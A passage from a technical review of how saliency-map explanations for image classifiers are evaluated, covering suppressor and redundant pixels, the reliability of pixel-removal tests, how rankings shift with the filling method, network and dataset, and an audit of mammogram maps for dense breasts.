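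Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, conclude that separating the two requires knowledge of how the data came about. In their example, a patient's blood glucose rises with diabetes and also with the carbohydrates in a recent breakfast. Shapley values, a common scoring method, average what an input adds to the prediction over all combinations of the other inputs. They give a large breakfast a negative score, as though eating one made diabetes less likely, but the breakfast only explains part of a high glucose reading. Martin and Haufe's modified scores give the breakfast no importance, but computing them requires a diagram of which variable causes which, and nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph.

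It is not clear how common suppressors are in photographs. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects partly covering the one to be classified could be suppressors. Suppressors are easy to produce in synthetic images. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, includes images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped figure determines the class and smoothed noise covers the picture. The smoothing correlates pixels just outside the figure with pixels inside it, which makes the outer pixels suppressors. Saliency methods tend to highlight them. Scoring the maps against the figure's outline counts these pixels as errors, but an occlusion test may count them as correct. The 12 "uninformative" features in the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues were also suppressors.

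### Pixels that duplicate each other

Redundant pixels cause the opposite problem, because removing only one has no effect, as with $\max(a, b)$ earlier. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" if $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is above 0.5, and both pixels are 1 in the image. A third pixel has no influence, and removed pixels are set to 0. The correct answer is "yes". The table shows the gap for this image under three rankings.

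| Ranking | Gap, one pixel removed | Gap, two pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0 | −1 |

The best and worst rankings give different results only when two pixels are removed. The middle ranking starts with $x_1$, which is enough to determine the answer, but puts its duplicate last. It does as well as the first ranking in bottom-first removal, because $x_1$ is removed last in both. Only top-first removal shows that it missed the duplicate.

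A gradient map is likely to miss the duplicate pixel. If $x_1$ is even slightly brighter than $x_2$, the derivative of the maximum is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ is tied with the irrelevant pixel.

In the extreme case, every pixel gives the same information about the label. Shah and colleagues mention a dataset in which all features are positive in one class and negative in the other. Any single feature then reveals the label, so the gap is zero for every ranking at every level short of complete removal, regardless of the map's quality.

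*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses 21 small datasets built from the logical operations AND, XOR and OR, which is the same as taking the maximum when inputs are 0 or 1. Most of the datasets also include irrelevant inputs. Because every combination of inputs can be listed, it is possible to work out which inputs are needed for each answer. A true OR needs only one true input, so any others are redundant, while a true AND needs all of its inputs, so they are complementary. The paper tests small convolutional networks and transformers, and its main results come only from those that classified every case correctly.

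The test covered 14 saliency methods and checked whether any needed input scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Averaged over the datasets, with both classes counted equally, this happened in 26 per cent of cases for integrated gradients, the best method, and 46 per cent for Grad-CAM. The worst method, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, reached 53 per cent. No method was reliable for any type of rule, and all did poorly on XOR. Many methods did worse on complementary inputs than on redundant ones, but Grad-CAM did worse on redundant ones.

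Some of these failures may not be errors in the maps. A network can answer every case correctly while its output still varies slightly with inputs that should not matter, and a faithful map would show this. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this problem, which resembles the one with the null block in BlockMNIST.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also retrained networks after removing every input that scored no higher than the top irrelevant one. This is bottom-first removal with a different cut-off for each case. They did not try the reverse order, so their results give no accuracy gap. But their results do allow a direct check for class information in the mask, because truth tables show what share of the answers the remaining inputs can settle. The retrained networks' accuracy exceeded that share by 22 points for integrated gradients and by 54 points for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Even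 when they allowed for educated guesses about the missing inputs, the excess was between 4 and 21 points, depending on the method. The networks had probably learned to infer the answer from which inputs were missing. With photographs, researchers can only estimate how much the remaining pixels reveal.

### Rules that involve several objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested maps on simple pictures in which they controlled the rule that the network learned. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, each in a random place. They trained networks on seven rules. In the two simple rules, the label depends only on whether the large box is present or only on the letter. The other five involve several objects. For example, one requires both boxes, and another depends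 on the small box if the large box is present and on the letter if it is absent.

One check that a network had learned the intended rule compared its answers on groups of images that differed in a single object. This amounts to an occlusion test without unfamiliar images. Painting a box black produces the kind of image the network saw in training, so a change in its answer must come from the loss of the box.

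They then measured the share of each map's total score that fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, this share averaged more than half for all but four methods, and those four included the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Adding irrelevant objects to a picture lowered the relevant object's share, even though the rule had not changed. Under the complex rules, the share fell for every method, mostly to below half. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object in a picture whichever of the seven rules the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the maps.

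A map that highlights every object would probably have a positive accuracy gap here, though Kim and colleagues did not compute gaps. Its lowest-ranked pixels are empty background, and replacing them with black changes nothing. As with the leaking map, the gap would confirm that the map separates possible evidence from background, but it would not show which object decided the answer.

They also checked the finding by Shah and colleagues that adversarial training improves gradient maps. It held for the gradient and SmoothGrad under the simple rules. With or without adversarial training, all methods did worse under the complex rules than under the simple ones. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, the share on the relevant objects fell further, and in the worst cases it was far below half for every method, even under the simple rules.

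## How the gap changes with the settings, the model and the images

Researchers can check whether the result of a removal test holds for other images, networks or replacement pixel values, but not whether it is correct, because they don't know each pixel's true importance. If a small change in the procedure reverses the ranking of two saliency methods, the ranking depends on the procedure as well as the maps.

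### Agreement between tests and between images

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A psychological test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues had no way to check the validity of saliency metrics, so they checked their reliability.

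They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86 per cent accuracy and made five maps for each of the 10,000 test images. Four came from saliency methods: the input gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of relevance propagation that gives no negative scores) and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The fifth came from a Sobel edge filter, which ignores the network. They replaced up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the image, with either the dataset mean or random colours, and measured AOPC, the average fall in the probability of the predicted class, for each removal order. They also replaced 100 pixels one at a time and measured "faithfulness", the correlation between the pixels' saliency scores and the resulting falls in probability.

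Their main statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, treats each image as a judge who ranks the maps:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the rankings differ between images and $D_e$ is how much they would differ by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. With only two methods and many images, alpha equals $(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the share of images on which the better method ranks first. Alpha is therefore 0.36 if that share is 80 per cent and 0.64 if it is 90 per cent. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.65 indicate poor reliability.

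| Measure | Mean filling | Random colours | Mean filling, no edge filter | Random colours, no edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, top-first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, bottom-first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.65, so the method that wins on average often loses on a particular image. This is a good reason to distrust the score of a single map, but a weaker one to distrust the averages over 10,000 images, which had very narrow confidence intervals.

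But the averages for the two removal orders conflicted. With mean filling, gradient times input came first in top-first removal and last in bottom-first removal, where the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Tomsett and colleagues think mean filling is partly responsible. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and filling these areas with the mean removes little information. Filling the pixels along an edge with the mean changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so these maps do badly when those pixels are removed first.

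Signed scores also affected the gap. Gradient times input and SHAP give their lowest scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so removing those pixels should raise the probability of that class. The network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, which left almost no room for a rise, and both methods did worse than a random order in bottom-first removal. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80 per cent, both did better than random.

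In the same paper, the correlation between the two AOPC values across images was 0.77 for SHAP, 0.53 for gradient times input, 0.28 for the input gradient, and below 0.2 for the other two maps. A large fall is good in top-first removal and bad in bottom-first removal, so a positive correlation means that when a map looks good on an image in one order, it tends to look bad on that image in the other. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the two orders do not measure the same thing. Another likely explanation is that some predictions are fragile and collapse whichever pixels the tester removes. This fragility adds a similar fall to both orders, so the gap subtracts most of it. Tomsett and colleagues did not calculate the gap, and their results do not show whether it would have been more reliable.

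Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found a similar contradiction using accuracy and mean filling. They compared deletion with insertion for six gradient-based methods, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and three networks. The rank correlations between the two, calculated from their rankings, are −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. Grad-CAM, which they computed at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, was the only method to do worse than random in deletion and the only one to do better than random in insertion. They suggest that neither measure may capture anything useful.

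A milder explanation is that their deletion and insertion tests covered different removal levels. They removed at most 45 per cent of the pixels in deletion and restored at most 45 per cent in insertion. An image with the top 45 per cent restored is the same as one with the bottom 55 per cent removed, so deletion covered removal levels from 0 to 45 per cent and insertion covered levels from 55 to 100 per cent. Because these ranges don't overlap, subtracting one result from the other would not give the accuracy gap at any level. A map that is good at finding pixels that a nearly complete image needs can still be bad at finding the few pixels that are enough on their own.

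### Forty versions of one test

The choice of settings can change which method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured the area under the curve in top-first removal on handwritten digits, where lower is better. When random noise replaced the removed pixels, the input gradient did best, with 20.2 against 25.2 for relevance propagation. With blur, relevance propagation did best, with 19.3 against 23.0. They then searched 18 combinations of filling, step size and normalisation for settings that favoured a chosen method. On small chest X-rays, they found settings that ranked each of three methods first in turn, though one method led by only 19.55 to 19.95.

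They recommend averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings, which makes it harder to pick a favourable one. They admit that the tester still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and that a bad choice could make manipulation easier. They only tested removing the highest-ranked pixels first, so their results don't show whether the gap is as easy to manipulate.

Blücher and colleagues had tested this in January 2024. They ranked six saliency maps and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the probability of the predicted class, and repeated the test in 40 settings. The settings combined two ResNet-50 networks, four ways of dividing the image (into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 superpixels) and five fillings:

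- the dataset mean of each colour channel;
- pixels from a randomly chosen training image;
- a constant colour drawn from the colours in the image itself;
- a standard inpainting algorithm that works from the surrounding pixels;
- inpainting by a diffusion model.

The 40 settings produced 17 different rankings under top-first removal, 23 under bottom-first removal, and only seven when the same maps were ranked by the gap. Even 23 is a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven methods, but the rankings from either removal order alone disagreed about which method was best. Those from the gap disagreed only about the order of neighbouring methods low in the table.

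### Random removal and the stability of the gap

To find out why the rankings varied, Blücher and colleagues gave each setting a score that does not depend on any saliency map. They remove the superpixels in random order and average the probability of the class that the network predicted for the intact image:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f_{\hat{c}}\big(x_{\pi,s}\big)\right]$$

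Here $\pi$ is a random order of the $n$ superpixels, $x_{\pi,s}$ is the image after the filling has replaced the first $s$ of them, and $f_{\hat{c}}$ is the probability of the original class. The letters stand for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high score means that the network still recognises the image with many regions replaced. The score uses the probability of the original class rather than the network's highest probability, because blank patches can make a network confident that it sees a checkerboard.

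The choice of filling had the largest effect on R-OMS, which is another name for the random baseline. It accounted for 0.188 on the study's measure of variation, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. Filling with the diffusion model gave the highest scores. Filling with pixels from other training images gave low scores even though every pixel was natural, probably because the image then contained evidence for two different scenes. Single-colour fillings worked better with large superpixels, while both inpainting methods worked better with small ones because small holes are easier to fill convincingly.

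Top-first rankings agreed with each other in settings with a high R-OMS, while bottom-first rankings agreed best at medium values, because the random baseline limits how large each gain can be. The gap is the sum of the two gains, so R-OMS cancels and the limits always add up to 1.

For relevance propagation, the variance across the 40 settings was 0.0110 for the gain at the top, 0.0128 for the gain at the bottom and 0.0005 for the gap. Since the gap is the sum of the two gains, these figures determine how the gains vary together:

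$$0.0005 = 0.0110 + 0.0128 + 2\,\text{Cov}, \qquad \text{Cov} \approx -0.0117.$$

The two gains had a correlation of about −0.98, so a setting that reduced one increased the other by almost the same amount. The standard deviation was about 0.11 for each gain but only about 0.02 for the gap. The paper gives these variances only for relevance propagation, which had the largest gap of the six maps.

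This stability is an experimental result for these fillings and networks, and the algebra alone does not guarantee it. R-OMS drops out of the formula, but both removal curves still depend on the filling. If a filling destroyed the prediction after the first few superpixels were removed in any order, both curves would lie near zero and every map would have a small gap.

Blücher and colleagues then compared a wider set of maps in one setting, with inpainting from the surrounding pixels, 25 superpixels and the standard ResNet-50. These are the gaps for maps that score each pixel. "Smoothed" means averaged as in SmoothGrad.

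| Map | Signed scores | Absolute values | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.35 | – | – |
| Input gradient | – | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.19 | – |

Taking the absolute values of the scores nearly quadrupled the gap for gradient times input. With 25 superpixels, the test averages the scores of about 2,000 pixels in each, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Absolute values also widened the gap with 500 superpixels. For integrated gradients, taking absolute values hardly changed the gap, but smoothing halved it.

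The plain input gradient did slightly better than integrated gradients, even though integrated gradients has a stronger mathematical justification. This comparison depends on the baseline image used for integrated gradients, which was always zero here. Kakati and Puhan found that integrated gradients can have a much larger gap with noise baselines than with a mean-colour baseline.

Maps made by covering superpixels did well, but they have an advantage if they fill the covered areas the same way the test does. Shapley values had a gap of 0.47 when the map and the test used the same inpainting, and 0.40 when the map used the dataset mean instead. Both gaps are larger than the 0.35 for relevance propagation, so using the same filling cannot explain the whole lead.

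### Stable rankings can be wrong

The drop from 23 rankings to seven means the rankings are more reliable, but not necessarily more valid. For example, sorting saliency methods by the file size of their maps would give the same ranking in all 40 settings without testing faithfulness.

Comparing the settings cannot reveal an error that they all share. Blücher and colleagues used the same 100 photographs in every setting, two networks with the same architecture, and the average pixel score in each superpixel. If averaging signed scores puts gradient times input at a disadvantage, it does so in every setting, and the method's low rank would look like a stable property of the map. Similarly, the leaking map for the images with ten positions has a positive gap with any filling that erases the signal, so repeating the test with more such fillings would not reveal the map's fault.

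They also define consistency as closeness to the most frequent ranking, so a setting scores well for agreeing with the majority. Their better evidence is that the most frequent ranking was the same for both removal orders, and that the gap ranked the gradient-based maps in the same order as top-first removal with the diffusion model, the filling that disturbed the network least. These results make it less likely that crude fillings produced the ranking, but they are not evidence against errors that come from the photographs or from averaging the scores.

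### Small leads disappear when the filling changes

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, from September 2026, shows how much the removal method affects how well the test distinguishes a map from chance. The study measured the area under the confidence curve when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first from 116 scans. A lower area is better.

| Removal method | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
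|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Blocked attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers and scales them by gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. The scores of the two best maps hardly change between rows. The random order's score changes most, because black patches harm the prediction almost equally wherever they are.

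The replacement for the removed pixels mainly affected how far the methods stood apart from each other and from chance. The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but its figures support a weaker claim. The same two methods were best in all four versions, and they swapped places by margins of at most 0.01, while the confidence intervals extended about 0.02 on each side (less for black). HiResCAM came last with all three fixed fillings.

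Poolpol and colleagues also separated maps that explain one class from maps that are the same for every class. Plain attention maps are of the latter kind, since they show which patches the transformer attends to, whatever it predicts. Comparing them directly with Grad-CAM gives Grad-CAM an advantage because it receives the class as an extra input. To make the comparison fairer, they averaged each class-specific map over the three classes. They measured both deletion and insertion with blocked attention, and subtracting one from the other gives the gap in class confidence:

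| Map | For one class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.285 | 0.128 |
| HiResCAM | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.113 | 0.136 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.155 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.152 |

Grad-CAM's gap is about twice that of the attention maps when it explains one class, but about a third of theirs when it covers all three, so much of its lead comes from targeting a single class. The larger gap is a real advantage for someone who asks why the network called a scan malignant, because they want a map specific to that class. It is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM's way of computing a map is better in general. Averaging over the classes may also suit some methods better than others, and Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that it is the best way to remove class information.

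In November 2026, Kakati and Puhan repeated their comparison with a second way of filling in the removed pixels. These are the 95 per cent intervals, in logits, for MambaLIFT's lead in the gap over MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation, and over integrated gradients with the same noise baselines.

| Network | Filling | Lead over MambaLRP | Lead over integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
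| Smaller | Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | 1.54 to 1.70 |
| Smaller | Blur | 0.00 to 0.12 | 1.18 to 1.34 |
| Larger | Mean colour | 0.03 to 0.16 | 1.05 to 1.20 |
| Larger | Blur | −0.03 to 0.09 | 0.95 to 1.09 |

With blur, the lead over MambaLRP nearly disappeared, while the lead over integrated gradients shrank but remained large. This fits the results from the 40 settings, where changing the filling reordered only neighbouring methods. If the difference between two methods is smaller than the change in either one's gap between reasonable fillings, it is safer to call the result a tie.

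### One method on different networks

Blücher and colleagues compare two ResNet-50 networks that have the same architecture but different training. The standard network loses confidence quickly when mean-coloured patches cover the image. The other, from the timm software library, was trained on heavily altered images and often stays confident in the correct class even when much of the image is covered. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore patches of constant colour.

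Such tolerance can raise or lower the gap even when the maps are equally good. In the earlier illustration of evidence loss and artefact damage, the same map had a gap of 40 points or zero, depending on which mask caused more artefact damage. A network that uses the same evidence but tolerates blank patches would have a gap of 20 points in both cases.

A larger gap for one network than for another is therefore weak evidence that its maps are more faithful, including when one network had standard training and the other adversarial training. Nielsen and colleagues tried to make networks comparable by dividing the accuracy after each removal by the accuracy after random removal. This only partly helps, because accuracies of 5 per cent for the map and 10 per cent for random removal give the same ratio as 30 and 60 per cent, although the differences are 5 and 30 percentage points.

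The ranking of methods also changed between the three networks tested. One had standard training, another was trained on images with added noise, and the third was a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as probability distributions. In top-first removal, the input gradient ranked fifth of six on the standard network, last on the noise-trained one and second on the Bayesian one. The gradient may describe the Bayesian network better, or the holes may affect that network differently, and the removal test can't distinguish between these explanations.

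Rankings were much more stable between the two networks Kakati and Puhan tested, which differ in size but belong to the same family. With mean filling, the eight competitors ranked in the same order on both, except that gradient times input and the random order swapped the last two places. But SmoothGrad's gap fell from 1.36 on the smaller network to 1.07 on the larger one, while the gap for integrated gradients with noise baselines rose from 2.54 to 2.68.

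Samek and colleagues measured AOPC at several points while a network learned CIFAR-10 and found that AOPC rose and fell with the network's performance. They reasoned that a well-trained network picks up the relevant structures in an image, whereas a poorly trained one relies on global image statistics, so its maps are less meaningful. They suggested in 2015 that AOPC might help to judge a network without labels, since the test needs only the predicted class.

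The rise may simply reflect higher starting scores, because a class score that cannot be negative cannot fall by more than its starting value. If the score is a probability and training raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 on intact images, the largest possible AOPC triples even if the map is no better. The relation is also weak evidence about faithfulness. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should describe what the model has learned, however badly the model performs. If a network relies on the overall colour of the image, a faithful map would spread its scores widely, and removing a few regions would have little effect.

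### One network on different images

Changing only the images can change whether a method beats a random pixel order. When Samek and colleagues tested one scene classifier on two datasets, gradient maps did worse than random on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, the source of the classifier's training images. They suggest that the gradient describes how the score changes very close to an image, and that this is unreliable in regions where the network has had no training. Relevance propagation and an older method called deconvolution beat the random order on both datasets.

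All the maps beat random removal by a wider margin on ImageNet than on either set of scenes. ImageNet photographs tend to show a few clear objects against a less important background, while a cluttered scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere. When evidence is spread out, even a perfect map can do only a little better than a random order. The ImageNet test also used a different network, so the images may not be the only reason for the difference.

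Such differences also occur between classes in one dataset. On CIFAR-10, Tomsett and colleagues found that maps of frogs scored better than average in top-first removal and worse than average in bottom-first removal. The network's confidence generally fell more for frog images in both orders, which suggests its predictions for frogs are fragile. A tester who used only top-first removal might conclude that saliency maps explain frogs unusually well.

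The question matters in medicine, where groups of images correspond to groups of patients. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined whether saliency maps for mammograms are worse for women with dense breasts. Dense tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the cancers. The audit covered 1,345 views with a malignant lesion, 632 of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense breasts, from 751 patients. It used three convolutional designs and three kinds of map: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one window at a time. The classifier used for each view was trained without images from that patient.

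The audit uses the gap to check whether the maps mark pixels that the classifier relies on. Jaheen removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the breast's pixels in both orders, filled the holes with ROAD's interpolation method, and measured the malignancy logit. Dividing each logit by a constant that calibrates the classifier's confidence makes the values more comparable between classifiers. The gap was positive in 94 to 99 per cent of views. On average, it was 0.20 lower in dense breasts for Grad-CAM and 0.24 lower for occlusion, but neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment for the kinds of lesion and image in each group. This doesn't prove that the maps are equally faithful in both groups.

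The adjustment matters because dense and non-dense breasts contain different mixes of lesions. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8 per cent in the others. The adjustment had its clearest effect on the ratio of saliency per pixel on the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast. For Grad-CAM, this ratio was 45 per cent lower in dense breasts before adjustment and about 10 per cent lower afterwards, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Adjustment can also remove some of the effect of density itself. If dense tissue hides some kinds of lesion more than others, the mix of lesions that radiologists find is partly a result of density.

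Three controls help to show where the remaining differences come from. A conspicuity map, which marks small bright spots without a classifier, also scored lower on lesions in dense breasts, so part of the difference comes from the images. The unadjusted differences were larger for the saliency maps than for the conspicuity map, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference for occlusion was clearly larger. Grad-CAM maps of networks with random weights showed no difference between the groups, so the difference depends on what the classifier has learned.

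The remaining control tests the classifier directly. Jaheen filled in the lesion and a 5-millimetre margin using the surrounding tissue, recorded the fall in the calibrated logit, and subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on other tissue. The accuracy gap does not measure this, because if a classifier relied on some feature far from the cancer, a faithful map would highlight that feature and still have a large gap.

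By this test, the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts. The difference was 0.34 logits before adjustment and 0.24 after adjustment (interval 0.02 to 0.46). The classifiers were also worse at telling malignant from benign lesions in dense breasts. A map that puts less saliency on the cancer in a dense breast may therefore accurately describe a classifier that relies less on it.

The choice of network also affected the comparison. After adjustment, the occlusion maps still showed less saliency on lesions in dense breasts, but most of the difference came from EfficientNet, one of the three designs. For Grad-CAM, retraining the same design from a different random start changed the adjusted difference about as much as switching to another design.
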